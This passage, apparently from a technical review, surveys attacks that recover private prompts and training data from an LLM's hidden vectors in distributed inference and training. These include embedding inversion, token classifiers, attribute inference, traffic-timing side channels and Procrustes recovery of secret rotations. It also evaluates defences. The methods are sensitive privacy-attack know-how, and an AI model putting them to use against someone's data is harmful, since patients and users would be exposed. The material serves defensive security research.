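They developed a shortcut with two stages. In the first, the attacker treats the prompt's embedding vectors as unknown numbers and adjusts them until the layers turn them into something close to the received vectors. The difficulty is that many sets of numbers do this without corresponding to any text. Qu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the embedding table, and minimise

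‖*F*(*v*) − *A*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *E*(*t*)‖²

Here *A* is the set of received vectors, *F* the layers that produced them, *v* the estimated embeddings and *E*(*t*) the table's row for token *t*. The first term measures how closely *F*(*v*) matches *A*. The second measures how far each estimated embedding is from the nearest row of the table, and *λ* sets this term's weight.

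In the second stage, the attacker shortlists the ten tokens closest to the estimated embedding at each position, plus ten that a smaller language model predicts as likely. The attacker then runs these candidates through the layers and keeps the best match.

Qu and colleagues divided Llama-65B among four participants and put the attacker last, after 60 layers. The attacker recovered 88.4 percent of tokens in airline reviews, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method. With three to five participants, and the attacker at any position after the first, accuracy ranged from 87 to 93 percent. It also exceeded 90 percent on medical service records. Both stages improved accuracy, which was only 38.5 percent without the penalty and the short lists.

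Qu and colleagues' attacker recovered only 66 percent of names and other key terms completely, because these often consist of several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole term wrong. In one airline review, the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250", while most of the text after the opening sentence was perfect. The vectors may still have contained the missing information, because this attacker can only choose from a short list of about 20 tokens, whereas Thomas and colleagues' attacker keeps searching. Nobody in these studies ran the longer search on a 65-billion-parameter model, though the method would be the same and each run would take more computation. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B and found none.

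Qu and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks some of the weights. A requester can customise an open-weight model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the clinic did this, it would have to send each peer the adapters for that peer's layers, but it could withhold the rest. The attacker would then know the public model but only some of the adapters. Qu and colleagues' attacker first assumes that the missing adapters do nothing, recovers a rough text, adjusts the estimated adapters to fit that text, and repeats the process five times.

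This worked almost as well as having all the weights. The attacker recovered 85.4 percent of tokens on Guanaco-65B, a customised chatbot, and about 90 percent on two customised models with 30 billion parameters. One of those, Medalpaca, was adapted for medical questions. A clinic that kept its own adapters private would gain very little protection.

### An attacker without the weights

Luo and colleagues studied attackers who run both a client and a server. These attackers don't need the weights, because a hidden vector depends mostly on its own token, though also on all the earlier ones. When Luo and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" in the middle of a sentence, the vector at that position changed a great deal, while the vectors after it changed only slightly. All the vectors for the word "which", wherever it appears, therefore form a cluster.

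These clusters let the attacker classify each vector separately, using a small neural network trained on the client's examples to identify the token. About 200 examples per token are enough. The network does not use neighbouring vectors, so one mistake does not affect the next token, and prompt length makes no difference.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on four models, including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5, in a private Petals swarm because the public swarm was too unstable. Their results depended on which attacker they assumed.

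- The best-equipped attacker, with sample text similar to the target, recovered more than 90 percent of tokens at every layer tested, after sending about 2.4 million tokens through Phi-3.5.
- The second attacker has only text from another domain. A network trained on Wikipedia recovered 98 percent of tokens from Wikipedia text deep inside GPT-2, but only 61 percent from a set of questions, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in training. Luo and colleagues solved this by generating random sequences that ended in each missing token, which brought accuracy back above 90 percent. The attacker had to send about 30 times as much text.
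- The third attacker, with few queries and no sample text, may see each token in the vocabulary only once. This attacker compares each vector with the known examples, labels the clearest cases, trains a network on them and uses a language model to fill the gaps. With eight examples per token on GPT-2, accuracy fell from 99.3 percent near the start of the model to 20.3 percent after its last layer.

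The second attacker's method would have cost $183 at what OpenAI was charging for GPT-4o, and the third attacker's cheapest version about 8 cents. Petals does not charge for queries, so an attacker in an open swarm would mainly need time.

Even the third attacker can learn a lot from an incomplete result. One prompt was a question about when the word "Slavs" was used in the national anthem of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. At layer 20, with one example per token, the attacker recovered only 53 percent of its tokens. The result still contained "national anthem" and "Federal Republic of Yugoslavia", though "Slavs" had become "S1 Slaves". Luo and colleagues consider 40 percent enough to reveal the key ideas of a prompt. A clinic that wanted to hide a diagnosis would need to keep the recovery rate much lower.

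### What the attacks require

As described, all of these attacks require a way to learn which vectors a given text produces. Matching requires the weights of the layers before the peer, or a close approximation. The classifier requires examples from a client that produces vectors the same way the target's client does.

Matching also needs a vector for every position, or nearly every one. If one is missing, the attacker cannot check that token directly and has to carry several guesses forward to the next position. With 100 plausible tokens per position, one missing vector means up to 10,000 combinations at the next step, which is manageable, but three in a row would mean up to 100 million. The classifier reads each vector separately, so the attacker loses only the tokens whose vectors are missing.

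The clinic has no good reason to treat distributing the experts as protection, even though each peer then receives only a few of the clinic's tokens at each layer. Nearly the whole note can still pass through one peer over all the layers, and a peer with all the public weights could compare each token at whichever layer its vector arrived. The peer would also have to work out the order of the tokens, which Thomas and colleagues did for shuffled vectors. They tested only complete sets of vectors from a single layer, so their results do not establish how well matching would work on vectors scattered across layers.

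The theorem implies that the last token's vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover the exact text efficiently from that vector alone. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a less exact method, which trains a decoder on 2.68 million prompts and their vectors, all generated with the public weights of a small Llama model. The decoder then reconstructs a prompt's meaning, though not necessarily its wording, from a single hidden vector.

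## Inferring facts about the input without its full text

An attacker who can't restore the clinic's note word for word may still learn that the patient has diabetes. This is inference, which recovers a fact about the input, such as an illness, a location or a topic, whereas reconstruction recovers its words. The fact doesn't have to be stated in the text. From a note that reads "started metformin, recheck HbA1c in three months", a doctor would guess diabetes, and so might a classifier trained on enough medical notes.

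A fact also contains much less information than a text. Specifying 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 850 bits, although real text is more predictable and needs fewer. Specifying whether the patient has diabetes takes at most one bit. A protection that removed 95 percent of the 850 bits would still leave about 42, which could include the answer about diabetes. Several words in a note usually point to the same illness, so the attacker can miss some of them and still identify it.

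A defence can prevent nearly all exact reconstructions and still leak most of the text. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, which blends each hidden vector with a private decoy from an earlier batch. Attackers recovered at most 1.48 percent of GPT-2 passages exactly, but they still recovered 83 to 91 percent of tokens and 48 to 66 percent of names. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 27 to 32 percent.

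Recovery also depends on the kind of text. Without any defence, a simple linear decoder recovered 63 percent of tokens from Wikipedia passages and 100 percent from synthetic clinical notes generated from templates. The second figure doesn't apply to real medical records, which vary more. But clinical notes that follow a standard form are likely to be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

### Finding facts without labelled examples

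To infer a fact from vectors, an attacker would normally train a classifier on labelled examples, such as vectors from notes about diabetic patients and vectors from other notes. This works only for facts the attacker has thought of in advance. Sun, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Neighbors Know?*, describe an attack called REVEAL that needs neither labels nor a list of facts. They tested it on image classifiers.

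1. The attacker runs a collection of captioned pictures through the model and records their vectors.
2. When a target's vector arrives, the attacker finds the pictures with the most similar vectors and takes their captions.
3. A language model picks out features that recur in those captions, such as an indoor setting.
4. The language model turns each feature into a keyword rule. For an indoor setting, the rule might look for "couch" or "carpet" and exclude "grass". The attacker uses the rule to label the whole collection automatically.
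5. The attacker estimates how much the vector reveals about the feature beyond what the model's own prediction reveals.

The last step matters because some features follow from the prediction. If the model's answer is "dog", nobody needs the vector to know that the picture contains fur. Sun and colleagues define the excess leakage as

KL( *q*(*S* | *z*, *y*) ‖ *q*(*S* | *y*) )

Here *S* is the feature, *z* the vector, *y* the predicted class and *q* an estimated probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose 20 percent of dog pictures show a living room, and the vector raises the estimate for one of them to 80 percent. The excess leakage is then 0.8 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.2/0.8), or 1.2 bits.

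On 160 synthetic images and six models, REVEAL found 109 distinct attributes with substantial excess leakage. A check with a separate vision model confirmed that up to 97.6 percent of the attributes were in the images. The attack still missed a lot; on ConvNeXt-Tiny, for example, it found a secondary object or the background in only 39 percent of cases.

Sun and colleagues expect the method to extend to other kinds of data. An attacker targeting the clinic could run a large collection of public medical texts through the open-weight model, find those with vectors closest to the clinic's, and look for what they have in common. The texts wouldn't need labels, but some would have to resemble the note. If the note concerned a rare disease that none of the texts covered, the nearest ones could at best suggest a related illness.

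### What one vector reveals about a prompt

The decoder in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* uses a single vector of 2,048 numbers, taken after the model's last layer. A small network expands it into 48 vectors, and a text model called T5 takes these as input, as if they were the embeddings of a sentence, and generates a prompt.

In a test on 1,024 prompts, the recovered text had an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. It contained the prompt's sensitive keyword in 88.7 percent of cases. One prompt containing "pregnancy" came back as a request to repeat "hello pregnancy", and in another, "sadness" became "sleep".

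We can infer little from these figures about a 50-token medical note. Every test prompt was an instruction to say "hello" followed by one keyword, so a recovered prompt could get the keyword wrong and still be very similar to the original. The model was also about to produce the keyword from the vector, so the public output layer alone could often have revealed the keyword. On the other hand, the decoder had only an estimate of the vector, based on the device's electromagnetic emissions, while a peer that runs the last layers would have the vector itself.

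The attacker's training data did not include the wording of the test prompts, but it covered a broad range of instructions, questions and conversations, including medical ones. Recovered versions such as "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words" suggest that the data contained similar requests, so the decoder might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of document.

### What remains from an earlier turn

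Some recent models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers. Attention stores separate keys and values for every past token, whereas a recurrent layer keeps one fixed-size block of numbers, its state, and updates it with each token. Each number in the state mixes information from many tokens, so the clinic can't remove a diagnosis by deleting the entry for one word.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small part of a model's recurrent state reveals in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They wrote conversation histories for invented people, each with one of four private conditions, then trained a classifier on 384 people and tested it on 128 others. For the model Qwen3.5-2B, the classifier received 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.174 percent), each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8. It identified the condition for 84 percent of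 people in one run and 89 percent in another, compared with 25 percent by chance. It identified a secret word in the same histories less often, at 43 and 34 percent, where chance was also 25 percent. On a smaller model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, 32 well-chosen numbers were enough to identify the condition for 75 percent of people.

The information faded as the conversation continued, but some remained. After 24 more turns on public topics, the same classifier identified the condition for 42 percent of people. In control conversations with the same public turns but a different condition, it gave the original answer 21 percent of the time.

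A peer that processed the clinic's note could already have kept the note's vectors, so the state reveals little more to it. The greater risk is that someone else gets the state later, such as a replacement peer that takes over the session or an intruder who breaks in after the clinic has moved on to harmless questions. Fu and colleagues recommend protecting the state as carefully as the original prompt, and clearing or recomputing it between sessions. The clinic can follow this advice on its own machines, but it can't check that an untrusted peer has deleted the state.

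Fu and colleagues also inferred personal attributes from comments by 300 synthetic authors. Their age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years from always guessing the median. They predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer would.

In all these tests, the attacker trained on labelled examples from the same source as the target. The examples described different people, and the experiment on private conditions also used different wording, but the histories had the same structure. An attacker who trained on one clinic's records and attacked another's might do worse.

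The four conditions were also equally common, unlike real illnesses. Suppose a classifier detects an illness in 90 percent of patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of those who don't. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the illness, the classifier flags 90 of them and 495 others, so only about 15 percent of the patients it flags have the illness. An attacker who sees several notes about the same patient can combine them to become more certain.

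### Private data in training

A clinic might also train a model on its notes using other people's computers. Hidden vectors then cross the network just as they do when the model answers a question. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, developed an activation inversion attack for this setting. They split a model's training among six participants and made the third one semi-honest.

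The attacker builds a surrogate dataset by running public Wikipedia text through the original, public version of the model and recording the vectors that would reach the third participant. The attacker then trains a second model to turn these vectors back into text, and applies it to those from the private training run. This works because further training changes the vectors only moderately. For the same text, the similarity between the old and new vectors was close to 100 percent in the early layers and above 50 percent in the later ones.

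The private data included randomly generated personal records. The table shows the percentage of entries that Dai and colleagues recovered with every letter and digit correct, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Entry | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Street address | 56 | 57 | 41 |
| Email address | 55 | 62 | 42 |
| Phone number | 25 | 42 | 16 |
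| Long random identifier | 17 | 4 | 10 |

The paper's introduction reports that the attack recovered 62 percent of email addresses from GPT2-XL, but its detailed results list 62 percent for Bloom-7B1 and 55 percent for GPT2-XL. Either way, the attack recovered far more than prompting the finished model did. The better of two prompting methods extracted 18 percent of email addresses from Bloom-7B1 and none from Llama 3 8B.

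The attacker's text did not have to closely resemble the private records. The attack worked with Wikipedia articles, even though the records contained data such as phone numbers. Recovery was still better when the two were more similar. On GPT2-XL, word overlap between the recovered and original text (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.98 for a general text collection and 0.84 for the personal records.

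Using the same type of model mattered much more. When Dai and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with an inverter based on a different model, Qwen2.5, perplexity on the personal records rose from about 13 to about 1,800, and the attack became almost useless. This gives the clinic little protection, because a peer can tell the type of model from the layers it runs.

Training also exposes gradients. The gradient at each position shows how the vector there should change to better predict the next token, so it contains a clue to that token. When Politis and Pappas gave their GPT-2 attacker the gradients as well as the vectors, it recovered 37.8 percent of passages exactly, up from 13.7 percent with the vectors alone. Substituting gradients from other documents removed the benefit.

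### Length and timing

Some information would leak even if nobody could read the vectors. The peer and anyone watching the encrypted connection can learn the length of the note, because TLS adds only a small, constant amount to the size of a message. In the clinic's case, each compressed vector takes up about 4 KB, so an internet provider that sees a 205 KB transfer can work out that the note has about 50 tokens. Each token of the answer adds another 4 KB, which reveals the answer's length and the time between tokens.

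The length of an answer can reveal its content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers used total response time to estimate the number of output tokens, then used that number to infer the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. If the clinic's software writes either "no referral needed" or a full referral letter, anyone who can count the tokens can tell which one the patient got.

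McDonald and Bar Or infer the topic of a question from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the traffic apart. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could identify 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without false alarms for 17 of the models. They tested the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data, but that data included 80 other versions of the same question, sent to the same model. An observer would need new examples to detect questions about another topic, such as diabetes.

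These results don't apply directly to a swarm. Chat services send text, so a packet's size also depends on the number of letters in it, and *NetEcho* (2025) describes how observers can use this to estimate word lengths. Hidden vectors are all the same size, whichever token they represent, so they reveal the number of tokens more precisely than text does, but not word lengths. Timing can still vary with the content. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that infer a conversation's topic from response times, which can depend on how predictable the text is.

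Power use can also leak information. Fu and colleagues estimated people's ages from the power consumption of a shared graphics card, which was possible because the recurrent state affected which experts ran. The average error was 9.6 years, only slightly better than the 11.3 years from guessing the median. The attacker also needed the ability to send repeated requests to the target's session.

McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting fake packets. Each made their attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The clinic could hide the length of its notes more completely by padding each one to 256 tokens, though this would increase each transfer from 205 KB to about 1 MB and make the peers process the padding. It would hide the length from an internet provider, but not from a peer that could recognise the padding vectors and leave them out of its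 count.

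## Whether a codebook or coordinate system can stay secret

The second premise of the safety argument is that a secret codebook or coordinate system can stop an attacker from learning which vectors a given text produces. How long the secret lasts depends mainly on the form of the vectors the peer receives and on how many texts its operator can match to them.

### Indices, quantised vectors and unquantised vectors

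Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. With 256 entries, an entry's index takes 8 bits, so the clinic's 50-token note shrinks to 50 bytes. But 256 entries are far too few to represent vectors of 4,096 numbers accurately. Product quantisation addresses this by cutting each vector into pieces and giving each piece its own codebook. For example, software can cut a vector of 192 numbers into 48 pieces of four and record each piece as one of 256 entries. The result takes 48 bytes, and the entries can combine in more than 10<sup>115</sup> ways.

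A requester with a private codebook can send a peer three different things.

- If the peer gets only indices, such as 17, 203 and 17 again, it can store or forward them but cannot usefully compute on them, because entry 17 is no more similar to entry 18 than to entry 203. To run an expert, the peer needs the vectors behind the indices, and giving it the codebook would end the secrecy.
- If the peer gets quantised vectors, the clinic has already looked up each index and sends the entry itself. The peer can process it like any other vector.
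- If the peer gets unquantised vectors, the codebook protects nothing, because the clinic hasn't applied it to what it sends.

### Collecting the codebook

Quantised vectors are themselves the codebook entries, so a peer that receives them can simply write the codebook down. Suppose there are 256 entries, all equally likely. Once the peer has seen *k* of them, the next vector is a new one with probability (256 − *k*)/256, so the peer waits for 256/(256 − *k*) vectors on average. Adding up these waits from *k* = 0 to *k* = 255 gives

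256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/256) ≈ 1,568

At 50 vectors per note, the peer can expect to collect half the codebook after four notes and all of it after about 32. Product quantisation barely slows this down, because every vector reveals one entry from each of the 48 codebooks, and the peer would need about 2,550 vectors to complete them all. Real text uses some entries much more often than others, so the rarest would take longer to appear, but fewer notes contain them.

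The peer still doesn't know what each entry means. If it runs an open-weight model's experts unchanged, it can work this out too, because the entries must be in the coordinate system those experts use. The peer can run medical text through a copy of the model and record which words produce vectors close to each entry.

If the coordinate system is also secret, the entries work like the symbols in a substitution cipher. An attacker can analyze them the same way, by counting how often each entry occurs and which entries tend to follow it. The clinic's standard headings would help the attacker because they put the same words in the same places.

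A codebook can make it easier to attack by counting repeated vectors, because quantisation gives similar vectors the same entry. In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) looked for exact duplicates among 10 million unquantised hidden vectors from the tenth layer of Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model. About 16 percent were duplicates, but nearly all of these came from the markers for the start and end of a text. Without the markers, the rate was 0.148 percent, because the words before a token change its vector. An attacker therefore has few repeats to count unless the vectors are quantised.

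The distances between codebook entries also leak information. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured this for document search, where each document has a single vector and documents on similar subjects have similar vectors. In a sample of 20,000 documents, 48-byte product-quantisation codes preserved 67.4 percent of each document's ten nearest neighbours, and 24-byte codes preserved 38.4 percent. Someone who identifies one document can therefore guess the subject of those around it. The codebook was public in this test, so an attacker with only the indices would learn less. However, a peer that has collected the entries is in much the same position as one with a public codebook.

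### A secret rotation

To hide the meaning of its vectors, a requester can change the coordinate system. The usual method is a secret rotation, which multiplies every vector by a square matrix *R* that satisfies *R*<sup>T</sup>*R* = *I*, where *I* is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. (Matrices of this kind, called orthogonal, can also mirror the space, which makes little difference here.) For any two vectors *x* and *y*,

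(*Rx*) · (*Ry*) = *x*<sup>T</sup>*R*<sup>T</sup>*Ry* = *x* · *y*

The rotation therefore preserves all inner products, and with them all lengths, distances and angles. This makes it useful, since attention and document search both depend on inner products. It also lets the peer calculate these quantities as well as the requester can.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, *R* contains nearly 17 million numbers, so nobody will find it by guessing. But an attacker with known pairs can calculate it. In two dimensions, one pair is enough. Suppose the attacker knows that the original vector (4, 3) became (0, 5). Both have length 5, and the rotation that turns one into the other is the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), because

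0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 and 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5

The attacker can now reverse the rotation for every other vector. If the clinic sends (−1, 2), for example, the original was (1, 2).

With more dimensions and some rounding error, no rotation fits every pair exactly, so the attacker looks for the rotation *R* that minimises Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Rx*<sub>*i*</sub>‖², where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an original vector and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> its protected version. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution has been known since 1966.

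1. Multiply each protected vector by the transpose of its original, and add up the results: *M* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard routine, to split *M* into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation: *M* = *USV*<sup>T</sup>.
3. Leave out the stretch. The best estimate is *R* = *UV*<sup>T</sup>.

This works because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so minimising the squared distances is the same as maximising the sum of the inner products between each *y*<sub>*i*</sub> and *Rx*<sub>*i*</sub>. *UV*<sup>T</sup> gives the largest possible sum. Finding the rotation exactly requires about as many independent pairs as there are dimensions, which for the clinic is about 4,096 pairs, or 82 notes.

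But a peer may not need any notes, because it can get the pairs from the weights. An expert trained on the original axes produces nonsense from rotated vectors, so the clinic also has to rotate the expert's first weight matrix and send *WR*<sup>T</sup> instead of *W*. Each row of *W* is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the same row of *WR*<sup>T</sup> is its rotated version. If *W* is public, the peer has both versions of every row, and each row gives it a known pair. Belikov and Fedotov make the same objection to two earlier designs, which relied on secret permutations and fail once the original weights are public.

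### How many known pairs an attacker needs

Kurilenko tested a secret rotation in a document search system. An encoder turned each document into a single vector of 384 numbers. The system reduced each vector to the 192 directions in which the documents varied most, then rotated all the reduced vectors with the same secret matrix. An attacker who knew some pairs of original and rotated vectors estimated the matrix by the Procrustes method and tried to identify other documents.

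| Known pairs | Similarity of recovered vector to the original (1 is perfect) | Right document ranked first among 10,000 | Right paragraph ranked first among 100,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The attacker recovered the rotation almost exactly with 192 pairs, one for each dimension that the system rotated out of the encoder's 384. Far fewer pairs were enough to identify documents. With 50 pairs, the attacker learns how the rotation acts on only 50 of the 192 dimensions, but a partly recovered vector can still be closer to the right document than to thousands of others.

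The paragraph lookup works only if the attacker already has a copy of the text, for instance in a public or leaked collection. When Kurilenko removed the target paragraphs from the attacker's collection, the closest match shared almost no words with the target. The lookup therefore threatens the clinic's leaflets and standard letters more than it threatens a unique note, although an attacker could pass the recovered vector to an inversion attack instead.

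These results are for document-retrieval vectors, so applying them to a language model's hidden vectors is an inference. The Procrustes calculation is the same for both, but the number of pairs needed for a useful result depends on how the vectors are spread out. Hidden vectors may require fewer pairs, because Belikov and Fedotov found that the Llama-2 vectors, with 4,096 numbers each, varied mostly along about 123 directions, by a standard measure of effective dimension. Three known notes would give the attacker 150 pairs, which would not determine the whole rotation but might reveal enough of each vector to identify its token.

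### A separate key for each group of records

SHARD, Kurilenko's alternative to a single rotation, splits each document's vector in two. The first part, the routing prefix, holds the directions in which documents vary most. SHARD leaves it unprotected so the system can use it to shortlist documents. (The prefix is unrelated to the router in a mixture-of-experts model.) In the main tests, the prefix had 96 of the vector's 384 numbers. SHARD groups documents with similar prefixes into cells and rotates the other 288 numbers with a different secret key for each cell.

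To rank the shortlist, the requester rotates the query with the key of each cell involved and sends it encrypted. The rotation doesn't change the inner products, so search quality barely drops. It stayed within 0.009 of the unprotected system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Separate keys make scattered known pairs less useful, because a pair from one cell doesn't help with another cell's key. The table shows how many pairs Kurilenko's best attack needed to identify at least 90 percent of target documents from the rotated part alone.

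| Cells | Known pairs in total | Average per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 16 | 512 | 36 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 35 |
| 256 | 8,192 | 34 |

The total number of pairs an attacker needs rises with the number of cells, but the number per cell barely changes. An attacker who wants one particular record would need only about 32 to 36 pairs from its cell, however many other cells there are. Kurilenko's own tests disproved an earlier draft's assumption that a cell was safe until the attacker had 288 pairs, the number needed to determine its whole key.

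Kurilenko also ran Vec2Text, a program that turns a document's vector back into text, on the protected vectors. The attacker in this test knew everything except the cell keys. Word overlap with the original text fell from 0.665 without protection to 0.242 with it. But an attacker who ignored the rotated part of the vector and used only the prefix reached 0.433, so the protection helped less than the drop to 0.242 suggests. With eight known pairs, the score was 0.450. The test used only 24 news articles. The prefix was a quarter of the vector for 12 of them and half of it for the other 12.

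Old records can still be recognised after the keys change. Kurilenko made two copies of a set of 10,000 records, gave the second copy new keys and a new order, and tried to match records between them. With 64 cells, the lengths of the rotated parts matched 99.6 percent of records, while the unchanged prefixes and the pattern of inner products within each cell each matched 99.9 percent. Giving every record its own key removed that pattern, but lengths still matched 99.4 percent. Even when only a quarter of the records appeared in both copies, prefixes and lengths each identified nearly all of the shared records. Rounding every number to 8 bits made lengths less reliable. When the copies had half their records in common, lengths then matched about half of the shared records.

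An attacker who has identified a record under one key can find it again after a key change and use it as a known pair for the new key.

### Attacks with few known pairs or none

The Procrustes method assumes that the secret is a rotation. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, developed an attack without this assumption, so a requester would gain little by switching from a rotation to some other secret matrix. The attacker chooses an encoder of their own and trains a text generator to turn its vectors back into text, using 150,000 public sentences. They then look for the matrix that best converts the victim's vectors into their own encoder's vectors. The least-squares solution is

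*W* = (*E*<sub>V</sub><sup>T</sup>*E*<sub>V</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*E*<sub>V</sub><sup>T</sup>*E*<sub>A</sub>

where the rows of *E*<sub>V</sub> are the victim's vectors for the known texts and the rows of *E*<sub>A</sub> are the attacker's vectors for the same texts.

Chen and colleagues measured the result with Rouge-L, which scores the overlap in words and word order from 0 to 100. One known pair scored about 10. They count this as a partial success, but random vectors scored 7, so a single pair reveals very little. Thirty pairs raised the score above 20, and 1,000 pairs raised it to between 38 and 46, including about 41 for two commercial encoders from OpenAI. The generator scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, so it probably caused much of the remaining error. None of the defences Chen and colleagues tested stopped the attack.

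An attacker can also translate vectors without any known pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a method that translates vectors from one encoder's space to another's without access to the first encoder. The attacker needs a large collection of vectors from the unknown encoder, another encoder to translate into, and some idea of what kind of text the vectors encode, such as English prose. The method relies on different encoders arranging texts in roughly the same way, so that two texts with similar vectors in one space also have similar vectors in the other.

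Jha and colleagues trained a network to translate vectors between two encoders in both directions. Training had three main aims: a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and the relationships between vectors should survive translation. They used a million vectors from each encoder, all from different texts. In tests with 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translated one in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of encoders.

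The results were much less consistent for medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia-based training text. The translated vector was closest to the right one for between 1 and 100 percent of records. Jha and colleagues also used the translated vectors to guess ten diseases for each record. For encoders built on different models, at least one guess was right for 9 to 36 percent of records, compared with 3 to 20 percent without translation.

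*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar results with much less computation. It sorts the vectors in each space into about 20 clusters, then matches the cluster centres between spaces by how similar each centre is to the others in its own space. In the same way, someone who sees a rotated copy of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 can tell which corner is which from the distances alone. The method uses the matches to estimate a rotation by the Procrustes method, then refines the estimate many times. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, it found the right match for 96 to 100 percent of texts in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters, and even then the method occasionally settled on a worse solution, with about 90 percent accuracy.

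A secretly rotated copy of a known space should be easier to attack than a different encoder's space, because a rotation preserves distances exactly, while two encoders agree on them only approximately. But Dar drew both sets of texts from the same source, whereas an attacker would have to find public text that resembles the clinic's notes. Neither paper tested hidden vectors for individual tokens.

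Designers can also claim that vectors are safe to share because they fit more than one original. *GCA* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose participants keep their encoders private and share only the resulting vectors, and argues that these vectors do not uniquely determine the records. This guarantee is weak because, as *DECOY* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) points out, several originals may fit the same vectors and still be similar enough for an accurate estimate.

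Segalini and colleagues demonstrated an attack on encoded time series, such as a building's daily electricity use. The attacker, who knows only the range of possible values, finds the direction in which the encoded data vary most, assumes it runs from low values to high ones, and stretches it to fit the known range. This attack and a related one against added noise had up to 95 percent lower error than guessing the midpoint of that range.

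Segalini and colleagues' defence reshapes the data to be equally spread in every direction, rotates it, then gives every vector the same length. Perfectly symmetrical data look the same after any rotation, so an attacker without known pairs can't infer the rotation from the data's shape. Against the strongest versions of the defence, no tested attack without known pairs did better than guessing the midpoint. The defence wouldn't easily fit the clinic's system, though, because they train a new model on the reshaped data, while the clinic's peers run a model that expects ordinary hidden vectors.

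### When secrecy does help

A rotation gives much better protection if the weights are private. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) applied secret rotations to the vectors inside GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They modified the models slightly so that every layer works in rotated coordinates, trained them further on medical abstracts, and gave the server only the rotated weights. The client keeps the newly trained embedding table and output layer.

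The further training is essential because, if the embedding table is the public one, an attacker can identify nearly every token by the length of its vector, which a rotation doesn't change. A similar attack might work at later layers. The attacker could run a candidate text through the public model and compare its vectors' lengths and inner products with those of the received vectors, testing one token at a time as Thomas and colleagues did. Lengths would help less at those layers, since they varied by only about 4 percent in Belikov and Fedotov's Llama-2 vectors. But the attacker could also check each new token's inner products with all the earlier ones.

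Yukhimchuk and colleagues also tested attacks that try to line up the rotated weights with the public ones. These attacks became less effective as training moved the weights further from the originals, so the researchers chose a high learning rate to increase the difference. After training, the right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses at most 1.3 percent of the time, compared with more than 35 percent for a simple search of the public embedding table without a rotation. The modified models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones after the same training.

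Private training alone gave little protection in Politis and Pappas's GPT-2 experiment. But if a rotation is added, the attacker first has to find the right coordinate system, and the changes from training make that search harder.

None of these tests included known pairs, and Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that known texts or reuse of a key may allow stronger attacks. One simple attack would work because a token's embedding in Llama does not depend on its position, so under a fixed key the same token always reaches the first peer as the same rotated vector. Someone who knows the text of one note could list the vectors for its tokens and recognise them in every later note without finding the rotation.

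Sending little text also helps, at least against attackers with no known pairs. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of vectors from the unknown encoder, the share of correct matches for one pair of encoders fell from 92 percent to 81 percent with 50,000 vectors and 1 percent with 10,000. If the same thresholds applied to hidden vectors, the clinic would reach 10,000 after 200 notes and 50,000 after 1,000. Dar's method succeeded with about 26,000, so the safe amount may be much smaller than Jha and colleagues' results suggest.

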